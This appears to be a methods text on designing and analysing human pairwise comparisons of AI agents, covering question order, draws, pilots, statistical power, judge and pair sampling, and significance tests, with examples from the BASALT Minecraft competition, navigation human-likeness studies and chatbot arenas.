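Asking judges a second question can show that the first one misses something important. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, showed people pairs of answers to questions from sites such as Reddit and Quora, one written by a real user and the other by an AI. Judges said which looked more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. They thought the answers that the AI wrote without special treatment looked more human in only 6.7% of the pairs, but preferred them in 60.4%. In 57% of the pairs, judges preferred the answer that looked less human, so a study that asked only about human-likeness and treated the winner as the better answer would have been wrong more often than right.

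Zhang and colleagues warn that asking both questions on one page may have influenced the judges' choices. A judge who has just called an answer human may feel obliged to prefer it, or may assume that they are supposed to choose differently the second time.

BASALT 2022 asked many more questions. Its page for the village house gave judges the task description, example videos with explanations of what made them good, the two attempts, and these questions in this order:

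| What the judge decided | Answers allowed |
|---|---|
| Whether each player harmed the village | tick left, right or both |
| Who chose the better location | left, draw, right, not applicable |
| Whose structure was most like a house | same |
| Who was better at avoiding or removing unneeded blocks | same |
| Who was better at using the right type of blocks | same |
| Whose house matched the village's style better | same |
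| Whose house looked better | same |
| Who seemed more human-like | same |
| Who was better overall | left, right, draw |
| Why | at least 100 characters |

The narrower questions show where an agent fails, which an overall win rate does not. In the waterfall task, the winning team's agent made waterfalls about as reliably as the human experts but chose poor locations and took poor pictures. In the cave task, it searched likely areas reasonably well but struggled to find the cave.

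The specific questions also shape the overall verdict, as the organisers intended when they told judges that these questions might help them decide. But the list gives some qualities more weight than others. In the house task, most of the questions concern the building and only one concerns harm to the village, so a judge may treat appearance as most of the task. The question about human-likeness comes just before the overall verdict, which may make the two answers more alike than they would be on separate pages.

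In 2021, the organisers judged human-likeness in separate comparisons. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same team won both the main prize and the prize for the most human-like agent. This suggests that the two qualities overlap even when judges consider them separately, though one team is not much evidence. Separate comparisons take longer because somebody has to watch the videos again.

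If the study depends on one verdict, it seems best to ask for it first and put any diagnostic questions on a later page. Asking for it last makes more sense when the task has many requirements that judges might forget, as BASALT's tasks do. Either way, the researcher should use the same order for every agent and publish the pages judges saw, because readers cannot interpret the verdict without them.

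### Forced choice, draws and certainty

The navigation studies did not allow draws. They tested whether people could tell an agent from a person, and a "can't tell" button would let judges give up on difficult pairs. When judges have to choose, they sometimes pick correctly because of something they noticed but cannot describe.

BASALT did allow draws, and judges used them often. Milani and colleagues report these figures for 2022:

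| Task | Judgments | Share that were draws |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 722 | 27.8% |
| Make a waterfall | 682 | 30.8% |
| Build an animal pen | 914 | 44.2% |
| Build a village house | 731 | 43.8% |

Draws were most common in the two hardest tasks, probably because many agents failed completely and left judges little to compare. The organisers collected extra judgments for some tasks to make up for the draws. They spent $14,849 on the whole evaluation, or $4.87 for each valid judgment and $7.76 for each judgment that named a winner.

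In 2021, 80% of judgments were draws. At that rate and 2022 prices, each judgment with a winner would have cost about $24. The organisers took the fall in draws in 2022 as a sign that their setup worked, but they note that they had also replaced hired contractors with Mechanical Turk workers. Shah and colleagues thank eight people for supplying the thousands of comparisons in 2021, so a few people who were reluctant to name a winner could have raised the draw rate considerably. Crowd workers might avoid draws if they worry that a draw looks lazy and could cost them their pay.

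The agents had also changed by 2022. They could all move around the Minecraft world, so judges had more to compare. The 2022 judges also saw two human experts and an agent that acted at random, none of which appears on the 2021 leaderboard. Pairs that include an expert or a random agent are usually easy to decide, and this alone would lower the draw rate. The 2022 judgments are public, so anyone could recalculate the rate without those pairs. Until somebody does, the fall from 80% is weak evidence about whether one type of judge is more decisive than another.

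A draw can also mean several things. In BASALT's waterfall task, judges were instructed to select "Draw" on some questions if neither player had made a waterfall. The same answer could therefore indicate two equally good waterfalls, two complete failures, or a judge who had lost interest. Separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell" would distinguish these cases and take almost no effort to add.

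Without a draw button, judges who see no difference still have to pick an agent, and their picks can change the result. Suppose 100 people judge a pair, of whom 30 prefer agent A, 10 prefer agent B and 60 see no difference. If draws are available, A wins 30 to 10. Without draws, A wins 60 to 40 if the 60 split evenly. But if 40 of the 60 choose B because its video is longer, the result is 50 to 50. Randomising which agent appears on the left cancels out a habit of clicking one side, but not a habit of choosing the longer video. How to count draws in a significance test is a separate question for the analysis.

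A compromise is to force a choice and then ask how sure the judge is. The navigation studies used a five-point scale from "extremely certain" to "extremely uncertain". Chang and colleagues asked whether judges were guessing, leaning or certain. In their data, agreement was higher when judges felt certain, with an alpha of 0.55 for the 41 pairs on which all three did and 0.27 for the rest.

However, judges can feel certain and still be wrong. In the navigation study, judges' median certainty was the same whether they compared a human with the new agent or with one of the older agents, but they recognised the human far more often against the older agent. Certainty ratings can help to identify close pairs, but researchers should not use them to decide which judges to believe.

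### Testing the design on a few people

Researchers can easily find most of these faults with a small pilot before the main study. A fault that affects one judge in seven has about a 95% chance of appearing among 20 pilot judges. The researcher will probably change the study after the pilot, so the final results should exclude pilot judgments.

| What to do in the pilot | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|
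| Show only the first or last two seconds of each video and ask which is the human or the better agent | Recording or editing gives the answer away |
| Compare the length, brightness and picture quality of each agent's edited videos | The pairs differ in ways unrelated to the agents' behaviour |
| Count how often each agent appears on the left | The randomising software does not work |
| Include an expert against an agent that acts at random | Judges misunderstand the task, or the software has swapped the labels |
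| Ask judges to restate the question in their own words and say what they pictured | The wording has a second reading |
| Ask judges what they think the researchers hope to find | The instructions or labels reveal which agent is the researchers' own |
| Record how much of each video judges play | Judges decide without seeing the whole attempt, or the videos are too long |
| Ask people who chose a draw what they meant by it | One button covers "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell" |
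| Give half the judges only the main question | The extra questions change the main verdict |
| Ask judges what they wanted to see but couldn't | The video or summary hides something they need |

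## How many judges and how many pairs

Even a well-designed comparison can miss a real difference between agents if it has too few judgments. It can also give a precise result that holds only for the judges or pairs in the study. More judgments always help with the first problem, but they help with the second only if they come from new judges and new pairs.

### How many judgments reveal a difference

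Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, which means one study in five would miss the difference.

Suppose agent A would win 60% of judgments against agent B in the long run, and a researcher collects 194 independent judgments. If the agents were equal, A's share would fall between about 43% and 57% in 95% of such studies, so a share above 57% counts as significant. With a true rate of 60%, A's share has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 3.5 percentage points, and it lands above 57% in about 80% of studies. The general formula for the number of judgments is

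*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²,

where *p* is A's true win rate, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 to 80% power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| A's true win rate | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,560 |

Halving A's lead roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a simpler formula with nearly the same results, 196 judgments for a win rate of 60% and 785 for 55%. These numbers exclude draws. In BASALT's house task, where 44% of judgments were draws, a researcher would need about 345 judgments to get 194 with a winner.

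Close contests, which need more votes to settle, are fairly common. Lee looked at 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena, and six had a win rate between 40% and 60%. A typical one of these six would need about 500 votes for 90% power to detect a difference. On a platform where people compared AI-written code after running it, 41% of comparisons fell in the same 40% to 60% range.

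A small study that reaches significance will exaggerate the difference, a problem that *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* describes in research on perception. With 50 judgments, A must win at least 33, or 66%, for a p-value below 0.05. If A's true win rate is 55%, this happens about 8% of the time, and the measured lead is then at least three times the true lead.

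A study that finds no difference between the agents hasn't shown that they are equal. Lee recommends calling such a study underpowered unless it had enough judgments to detect the difference of interest. This matters most in tests of human-likeness, where a researcher could make it easier for an agent to pass by recruiting fewer judges.

Lee also suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and using it to plan the main study. In Lee's example, a pilot win rate of 56% from 50 judgments implies a main study of about 731 judgments. But the pilot's margin of error is plus or minus 14 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. It seems better to decide in advance on a win rate worth detecting, such as 60%, and plan for that. A pilot is more useful for estimating the share of draws and the share of judges who fail the checks.

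### When one judge gives several answers

The 194 judgments must be independent, but most studies ask each judge about several pairs. A judge who likes smooth movement will favour the smoother agent every time, so the sixth answer adds less information than the first answer from somebody new. The design effect is the factor by which this raises the number of judgments needed:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

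where *m* is the number of judgments per judge and ρ (rho) measures how alike one judge's answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different judges, and 1 if each judge always picks the same agent. With six judgments per judge and a rho of 0.2, the design effect is 2, so the researcher needs 388 judgments, or about 65 judges. In this example, a rho of 0.2 means that judges' personal win rates for A typically differ from the average of 60% by about 22 points.

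The next table extends the example, assuming a judge spends four minutes on the consent form, instructions and checks, then 90 seconds on each pair.

| Pairs per judge | Judges needed | Total judgments | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 | 18 |
| 3 | 91 | 273 | 13 |
| 6 | 65 | 390 | 14 |
| 10 | 55 | 550 | 17 |
| 20 | 47 | 940 | 27 |
| 50 | 42 | 2,100 | 55 |

The study needs at least 39 judges, however many pairs each judge sees. Sessions of three or four pairs are the cheapest here, because most of the paid time in shorter sessions goes to instructions, and longer sessions yield repetitive answers. If rho were 0.05, the cheapest session would have about seven pairs.

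Rho is hard to know in advance. Lee reports that correlation made almost no difference in the Chatbot Arena data, but that check tested for correlation between votes on the same prompt, and hardly any prompts appeared more than once. The check didn't measure how similar one person's votes are to each other.

The formula also assumes that judges do equal amounts of work. If a few judges do most of it, their tastes count for more and the design effect grows. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends equal workloads, although they made rankings more repeatable in only one of its two sets of translation ratings. In the other, a less even split did better.

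### Pairs are a sample too

The pairs are a sample of what the agents do, just as the judges are a sample of people. If every judge sees every pair once, the variance of the measured win rate (the square of its standard error) is

*V*/*P* + *W*/*J* + *R*/(*P* × *J*),

where *P* is the number of pairs and *J* the number of judges. *V* is the between-pair variance, which is large if A wins easily in some pairs and loses in others. *W* is the between-judge variance, and *R* is the remainder, which includes judges' reactions to particular pairs and plain chance.

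Hiring more judges shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. Suppose there are six pairs and *V* is 0.02, so win rates in individual pairs typically differ from the average by about 14 percentage points. The standard error then cannot fall below √(0.02/6), or about 0.058, however many judges you hire.

If judges see different pairs, the same formula works if the remainder is divided by the total number of judgments. The table compares four designs, all with rho at 0.2 and *V* at 0.02 (so *W* is 0.048 and *R* is 0.172). The last column gives the approximate power to tell a true win rate of 60% from 50%.

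| Design | Judges | Different pairs | Judgments | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges see the same six pairs | 65 | 6 | 390 | 6.7 points | 32% |
| The same, with ten times the judges | 650 | 6 | 3,900 | 5.9 points | 40% |
| Each judge sees six pairs from a pool of 60 | 65 | 60 | 390 | 3.9 points | 73% |
| Each judge sees six new pairs | 65 | 390 | 390 | 3.5 points | 81% |

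In the second design, having ten times as many judges barely increases the power, while using a pool of 60 pairs more than doubles it without extra judgments. The first two power figures are somewhat too high, because six pairs are too few to estimate *V* well.

The value of 0.02 is an assumption. For chatbots answering a fixed set of questions, Lee estimated a variance between prompts of 0.066, which would raise the minimum standard error with six pairs to 10.5 points. Clips of one navigation task may vary less than answers to unrelated questions, but that would need to be checked.

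Psychologists have the same problem when they test people's memory with a list of words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that researchers often average each person's answers over all the words, then run a statistical test that treats the people, but not the words, as a sample. This produces too many false positives, because a difference that depends on a few unusual words looks like a general one.

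The pairs also have to vary across the conditions the result is meant to cover. BASALT 2022 used ten Minecraft worlds for each task. Showing more pairs of videos from those ten worlds would not reveal how the agents do in other worlds, so the sample size for generalizing to new worlds is ten.

### What six shared pairs can show

In each of the three navigation experiments by Milani and colleagues, every judge saw the same six pairs. Fifty judges compared a human with each of the two older agents, and 92 compared a human with the new one. At a rho of 0.2, the 552 judgments about the new agent carry about as much information as 276 independent ones. That gives roughly 90% power to detect a 60% win rate for the human clips *in those six pairs*, so the number of judges was reasonable.

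The results extend fairly well to other Mechanical Turk workers of that time watching the same clips. To check whether the larger group of judges explained the new agent's success, Milani and colleagues drew 50 of its 92 judges at random 100 times. The confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy still included 50% in every draw. But each draw used the same six pairs, so the check could not show whether other clips would have given a different answer.

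If the between-pair variance was 0.02, the margin of error from the choice of pairs alone is about 15 points either way. (The multiplier is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96 because there are only six pairs.) The finding about the older agents still holds, since the median judge picked the human in 83% of pairs, 33 points above chance. The finding about the new agent is much weaker, because a result of 50% on these six pairs is compatible with judges picking the human in 65% of all possible pairs, which would mean they can often tell the agent from the human.

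So the study gives good evidence that the new agent looked more human in these clips than the older agents did in theirs, but only modest evidence that people in general cannot tell it from a human player. Even if these clips happened to make the agent look more human than it usually does, a repeat with new judges and the same clips would probably get the same result. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new stimuli (here, new clips) as well as new people, and often more of them.

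Adding more pairs would have taken little extra work. The 100 recordings of each agent and 40 of human players gave roughly 250 possible pairs per agent with matching targets, before excluding clips of unsuitable length. Because these pairs would reuse the same 40 human recordings, they would provide less information than 250 independent pairs, but far more than six.

One reason to show every judge the same pairs is to compare judges fairly. Milani and colleagues wanted to know whether people who play games recognise the human more often, and if each judge had seen different clips, some would have had easier ones. A compromise is to show each judge two shared pairs and four from a large pool.

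### Many pairs and too few judges

Other studies instead have too few judges. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) had three people each compare the same 400 pairs of AI-generated images. Its confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of judges. When two judges each chose an image, they chose the same one about 84% of the time, so their overall win rates were probably not very far apart. Still, three people are weak evidence of what other people would prefer.

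In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examine their own study and show that its results depended on which judges took part. Three Bangla speakers rated the emojis that eight language models chose to summarise 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. The usual analysis, which treats only the sentences as a sample, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the judges as a sample too, they found none. Leaving out one judge changed the winner in two of three cases, and one model ranked anywhere from first to last depending on which judge they left out.

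By their estimate, a reliable ranking would take 27 judges with the same 290 sentences. With three judges, no number of sentences would be enough. One judge was much more generous than the others on the five-point scale. A pairwise comparison would have removed that difference, but not the judges' disagreement about which models were better, which was the larger problem.

Emoji summaries may be an extreme case, since agreement was close to zero. But *Who and What?* (2026) reran a published analysis of text ratings and found something similar. Every significant effect disappeared once the statistical model accounted for differences between raters.

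### Splitting a budget between pairs and judges

A researcher who can pay for 1,000 judgments could get one judgment on each of 1,000 pairs or 20 on each of 50. Recent findings seem to conflict on which is better.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers is to collect one label for each of many examples. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that this result holds only with a large enough budget and under particular assumptions. Riley and colleagues likewise found that when professionals rated translations, rankings were more repeatable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

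By contrast, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons of AI models on tasks such as detecting offensive comments. It found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough, but almost always with more than ten people rating each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same money.

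The researchers disagree mostly because they were trying to measure different things. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), which shares two authors with *Forest vs Tree*, explains that more items work better for matching the majority's answer, while more people per item work better for capturing the full spread of opinion, such as whether a comment offends 10% of people or 40%. A win rate is an average over pairs, so the advice for the first aim applies. The variance formula supports the same choice, since replacing repeated judgments with judgments on new pairs shrinks the first term and leaves the others unchanged.

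Whichever split they choose, researchers have to keep track of who gave each answer. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of ignoring this information in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one dataset, separate groups of people had each rated a batch of 20 comments. An analysis that ignored the grouping needed 500 ratings to detect a simulated difference in accuracy, while one that took it into account needed 2,500.

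The advice to use new pairs assumes that they are cheap. Recording another twelve-second navigation clip costs almost nothing, but an agent that works for hours on a large software project may cost more to run than a judge costs to hire. The variance formula then gives a best number of judges per pair:

√(*c* × (*R* + *m* × *W*) / *V*),

where *c* is the cost of making a new pair divided by the cost of one judgment, and the other letters mean the same as before. With the example's values and six judgments per judge, the answer is one judge per pair if a new pair costs a hundredth of a judgment, about five if they cost the same, and about 15 if the pair costs ten times as much.

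Researchers can also use pilot data to choose these numbers. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowd study of explanations of what individual neural network units respond to, estimated the error for different ways of dividing its budget between inputs and people per input, and chose two people for each of 90 inputs.

If each pair gets only one judgment, nobody can tell whether judges agree. Kovuru and Jannu solve this in their design for an arena of computer-use agents by assigning three judges to a random share of the comparisons and one to the rest. The random choice matters because agreement on pairs picked for being interesting would not represent agreement across all the comparisons.

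It also helps to have one judge assess all the agents on a given task. In Riley and colleagues' German translations, this roughly doubled the chance that a repeat study would confirm the ranking, compared with assigning outputs to raters freely. A pairwise comparison does this automatically for the two agents in the pair. But Milani and colleagues gave each of three agents its own group of judges, so differences between the groups could account for some of the gap between agents.

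### Fatigue and the length of a session

The design effect is a reason to keep sessions short even if nobody gets tired. *How Many Participants?* also found, in simulations based on reaction-time experiments, that a fixed total of trials usually gave the most power when many people did a few trials each. Fatigue is another reason, because tired judges may start to click without looking.

Making up for random clicks takes more extra judgments than just replacing them. If a fifth of all judgments are random, a true lead of 60% to 40% shrinks to 58% to 42%, and the study needs about 305 independent judgments instead of 194. Adding only enough to get 194 non-random judgments would bring the total to about 243.

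The best number of pairs per judge depends on the task, so researchers should use a pilot to find it. They can give each judge more pairs than planned for the main study, in random order, with gold questions early and late. If accuracy on the gold questions falls from 95% in the first few pairs to 80% after the tenth, each judge in the main study should stop well before the tenth pair. Time per pair is less informative because judges also speed up as they learn the task.

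### When to stop collecting

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the difference is significant makes a false positive more likely. Suppose two agents are equal and a researcher plans 200 independent judgments, testing after every 40. The probability that at least one of the five tests gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test at the end. With ten evenly spaced tests, it is about 19%.

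The easiest remedy is to preregister the number of judges and test once, at the end. The preregistration should specify whether this number includes all judges recruited or only those who pass the checks.

Researchers can still stop early if they plan for it. With five evenly spaced tests, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. In the 60% example, the researcher must then be prepared to collect about 240 independent judgments instead of 194, but the study will often finish sooner. This is worth doing when each judgment takes an expert an hour, but probably not when the whole study costs a few hundred dollars and finishes in an afternoon. Each early test must also account for judges who gave several answers. Leaderboards that stay open indefinitely or use earlier votes to choose the next pair need other methods.

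Extending a study because its result is "almost significant" is the same mistake as stopping early, since the researcher would have stopped if the first result had been significant. But a stopping rule is harmless if it doesn't depend on which agent is ahead. BASALT's organisers, for example, collected extra judgments for tasks with many draws. A rule such as "continue until judges have picked a winner 200 times" also favours neither agent.

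## Testing whether one agent beats another

Before choosing a significance test, a researcher must decide what counts as one observation. Suppose ten judges each compare agents A and B in six pairs of videos, without draws, and choose A 5, 4, 3, 6, 4, 2, 5, 4, 3 and 5 times. A wins 41 of the 60 judgments, or 68%. A test that treats each judgment as a separate observation gives a p-value of 0.006, while two tests that treat each judge as one observation give 0.039 and 0.070. The same answers can therefore look like strong evidence for A or miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

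The unit of analysis is what the researcher treats as one independent observation. If each judge answers once, about a different pair, the unit is the judgment. If each judge answers several times, the unit is usually the judge, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which tests how well a language model can predict individual people's preferences, takes one accuracy score from each of its 21 evaluators in each condition. *mimeo* (2026), which compiles experts' public work into skills for AI agents, uses the task as the unit in one analysis. It averages each task's results across four experts and three rounds of generation before testing, because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent observations.

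### Matching the test to the data

The tests in this table are nonparametric, so they don't assume that scores follow a normal distribution. That suits scores out of six, which can take only seven values. But the tests still assume independent units, so applying them to clustered judgments will produce p-values that are too small.

| Method | Data it suits | Null hypothesis | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
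| Exact binomial test | One judgment from each judge, on different pairs | Each judgment is equally likely to go to A or B | Independent judgments |
| Sign test on judges | One score per judge | A judge is as likely to favour A as B | Independent judges |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | One score per judge, compared with chance | Scores spread symmetrically around 50% | Independent judges, and distances from 50% that can be ranked |
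| Mann-Whitney test | One score per judge, in two separate groups | Both groups' scores have the same distribution | Independent judges, none of them in both groups |
| Friedman test | Scores for three or more agents from every judge | Each judge is equally likely to rank the agents in any order | Independent judges |
| Permutation test | Almost any data, including clustered data | Swapping the agents' labels makes no difference | The researcher swaps labels for whole clusters |
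| Bootstrap | Almost any data, including clustered data | None, since it gives an interval | Enough clusters to represent the population |

### Three p-values from ten judges

For the total of 41 out of 60, the binomial test gives a probability of 0.006 that 60 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly.

The sign test is the same calculation with judges in place of judgments. Seven judges chose A more than three times and one chose it less than three times. The test leaves out the two who chose it exactly three times. Eight coin tosses can fall in 256 ways, of which 18 are at least as lopsided as seven to one, so the p-value is 0.070.

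The signed-rank test also takes account of how strongly each judge leaned:

1. Subtract 3 from each judge's score, which gives 2, 1, 0, 3, 1, −1, 2, 1, 0 and 2, and drop the zeros.
2. Rank the other eight by size, ignoring the signs. Judges with the same size share the average of their ranks, so the four judges at distance 1 each get 2.5, the three at distance 2 each get 6, and the one at distance 3 gets 8.
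3. Add up the ranks of the judges who favoured B. There is only one, so the sum is 2.5.
4. Count how many of the 256 possible patterns of signs give either agent a sum of 2.5 or less. There are ten, so the p-value is 10/256, or 0.039.

Some software switches to an approximation when scores tie, which would give 0.027 or 0.033 here. With so few judges, it is better to ask for the exact version.

The sign test gives a higher p-value than the signed-rank test because it ignores the size of each judge's preference. The only judge who favoured B did so by the smallest possible margin, while four of the judges who favoured A chose it five or six times. The signed-rank test therefore gives the judge who favoured B little weight, but the sign test counts that judge as much as the one who chose A every time.

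The larger gap, between 0.039 and 0.006, comes from replacing 60 observations with ten. That would clearly be right if the judges had very different tastes, but there is little sign of this in the ten scores. Their variance is 1.43, and independent judgments with a 68% win rate would give about 1.30, so 0.006 may be close to the correct p-value. But ten scores are too few to establish this. They are also roughly compatible with a design effect of 3.7, which would make the 60 judgments equivalent to about 16 independent ones, and 11 wins out of 16 has a p-value of 0.21. A test on judges avoids having to guess how large the clustering is, but it has less power.

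Using the judge as the unit of analysis also requires a minimum number of judges. Even if five judges all choose A every time, the two-sided sign test and signed-rank test both give a p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06, so no result from five judges can be significant at 0.05. A study with three expert judges has to use a different unit, such as the task, and its conclusion then applies only to those three experts.

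### Shuffling and resampling whole judges

A permutation test makes the choice of unit explicit. If A and B are equally good, swapping their names throughout one judge's answers should make no difference, so a judge who chose A five times could just as well have chosen it once. The researcher makes every possible combination of swaps, or a few thousand random ones, and counts how often either agent leads by at least as much as in the real data. Ten judges allow 1,024 combinations, and 40 of them produce a lead that large, which again gives a p-value of 0.039. Swapping the names separately for each of the 60 judgments would give the binomial test's 0.006, because it treats every judgment as independent, even those from the same judge.

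The bootstrap gives a range for the win rate. The researcher draws ten judges at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a judge is drawn, the researcher includes all six of that judge's answers. The researcher calculates A's win rate in this sample, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. For these judges, the interval runs from about 57% to 80%. It is somewhat too narrow because ten people rarely cover the full range of opinion. An interval based on the *t* distribution would run from 54% to 83%.

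Both methods also work when some judges make more judgments than others. But if the researcher resamples only the judges, the interval doesn't reflect how the result might vary with other videos. The researcher can resample the pairs as well, though that works poorly when there are only six pairs.

### Two groups of judges, or several agents

The Mann-Whitney test compares the scores of two groups of judges, such as gamers and non-gamers. The researcher pairs every judge in the first group with every judge in the second. The test statistic, *U*, is the number of pairings in which the judge from the first group has the higher score, with ties counted as half. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, *U* should be close to half the number of pairings.

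Devlin and colleagues used this test in the 2021 navigation study. Thirty judges compared human players with the hybrid agent, which received a coarse depth image as well as its position and the direction of the target. On average, they picked the human in 84% of pairs. Another 30 judges compared human players with the symbolic agent, which received no image, and picked the human in 77% of pairs on average. The standard deviation was 16 points in both groups, so both averages are more than nine standard errors above 50%, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation.

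The difference between the groups is less clear. Devlin and colleagues report a *U* of 341 and a p-value of 0.046. Pairing each of the 30 judges in the hybrid group with each of the 30 in the symbolic group gives 900 pairs. The judge from the hybrid group was more accurate in about 62% of them, counting ties as half.

The Friedman test is for studies in which every judge scores the same three or more agents. The researcher ranks the agents separately for each judge, then adds up each agent's ranks. With *n* judges, *k* agents and rank sums *R*, the test statistic is

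*Q* = 12 / (*n* × *k* × (*k* + 1)) × Σ*R*² − 3 × *n* × (*k* + 1).

Suppose ten judges rank three agents and the rank sums are 13, 20 and 27. *Q* is 9.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 from the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The agents probably differ, but the test doesn't show which ones. The researcher can then compare them two at a time with signed-rank tests, as *PERSONAJUDGE* does. Milani and colleagues could not have used the Friedman test on their three navigation agents, because each agent had its own judges. The Kruskal-Wallis test is the equivalent for separate groups. With many agents, researchers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model instead.

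### Several tests at once

Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. If three independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 14%, and with 20 tests it is 64%. A correction keeps that chance at 5% for a family of tests, meaning the tests that together support one conclusion.

Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with three tests, each p-value has to be below 0.0167. With Holm's correction, the researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that isn't below its threshold. Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives and never rejects fewer null hypotheses, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

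Devlin and colleagues report three Mann-Whitney tests between their two groups of judges:

| What the test compared | Hybrid group | Symbolic group | *U* | Reported p-value | Two-sided p-value recalculated from *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which judges picked the human | 84% | 77% | 341 | 0.046 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Uncertainty, from 1 (certain) to 5 (uncertain) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 257.5 | 0.002 | about 0.004 |
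| Share choosing the hybrid over the symbolic agent when judges saw both | 78% | 62% | 328 | 0.013 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

If these three tests form one family, all the reported p-values remain significant under Holm's correction, but 0.046 is not significant under Bonferroni's. The *U* statistics and group sizes determine the p-values, apart from a small adjustment for tied scores. When the p-values are recalculated from them, only the difference in certainty remains significant under either correction.

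The reported 0.046 and 0.002 look like one-sided p-values, which count only results in one direction and are half as large as two-sided ones. The software may be the reason, since an older version of SciPy, a widely used Python library, had a Mann-Whitney function that returned half the two-sided p-value by default, according to its documentation. This is a guess, and it would not explain 0.013, which matches neither the one-sided nor the two-sided value. A one-sided test is legitimate when the researcher predicted the direction, but Devlin and colleagues had predicted the opposite one. They expected the hybrid agent to be more human-like than the symbolic agent, and judges picked the human more often against the hybrid. A one-sided test of their prediction would have given a p-value above 0.9.

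Researchers have to choose which tests to correct together as a family, and the choice matters a good deal. *mimeo* groups the six comparisons within each experiment, which cover two qualities and three rival methods. Xu and Malkin surveyed participants' use of AI and corrected across every comparison with Šidák's formula, which replaces a p-value *p* with 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for *k* tests. Their p-value rose from about 0.12 to 0.97, which implies a family of roughly 28 tests. It seems better to name one main comparison before collecting data, test it without a correction, and correct the secondary ones as a family.

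### What to do with draws

Researchers can drop draws, count each draw as half a win for each agent, or count draws against the agent that is supposed to be better. In the earlier example of 100 judgments, A won 30, B won 10 and 60 were draws.

Suppose agent A wins 30 of 100 comparisons, loses 10 and draws 60. Dropping the draws leaves 30 wins out of 40, or 75%, with a p-value of 0.002. This tests whether judges favour A when they see a difference. Counting each draw as half a win gives A a score of 60 out of 100. It is a mistake to enter that score into a binomial test, which gives a p-value of 0.057 and makes the result look non-significant. The binomial test treats each draw as a coin toss that could have gone to either agent, but a draw always gives each agent half a point and so adds no random variation. A test that allows for this also gives a p-value of about 0.002.

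Dropping draws and splitting them therefore test the same null hypothesis, that A wins as often as it loses. Dropping them gives A a lead of 75% to 25% among decided judgments, while splitting them gives 60% to 40% among all judgments. *mimeo* drops draws for its sign test but counts each as half a point in the share it reports. When there are draws, the p-value and the percentage in such a study are based on different sets of judgments.

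If draws count against A, the researcher is instead testing whether A wins more than half of all judgments, and 30 wins out of 100 is clearly not enough. This is the right test for a buyer who will replace B with A only if the improvement is usually visible.

How draws are counted matters most in close contests, where draws are most common. Among the Chatbot Arena pairs that Lee examined, the median share of draws was 11.4% overall and 21.1% when the two chatbots were within ten points of an even split. For a fairly close contest, with a smaller lead than 90% of pairs, Lee found a lead of 13.3 points above an even split without draws, 10.5 points with each draw split into half-points, and 9.3 points with draws counted against one side. The number of judgments needed for 90% power was 186, 300 and 385, respectively. Part of the rise to 300 comes from a formula that treats half-points as if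 they varied as much as wins and losses.

Splitting draws evenly between the two agents has an advantage over dropping them when the unit of analysis is the judge. If a judge answers "draw" five times and chooses A once, dropping the draws gives A a score of 100%, the same as if the judge had chosen A all six times. Splitting them gives A 3.5 out of 6, or 58%, which is a much better description of a judge who hardly saw a difference.

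Splitting "no preference" votes can also make agents look more alike than they are. In simulations for *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), observers chose "no preference" whenever the difference was below a threshold, and the analysis split those votes. The estimates became more precise but understated the real differences. The guide advises users of its software not to offer the option, because the software did not model draws properly.

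### The navigation agent that passed

Devlin and colleagues had no formal rule for when a navigation agent passed as human, but Milani and colleagues introduced one. They calculated each judge's accuracy, the share of six pairs in which the judge picked the human, and used 10,000 bootstrap samples to find a 95% interval for the median accuracy. An agent passed if the interval included 0.5.

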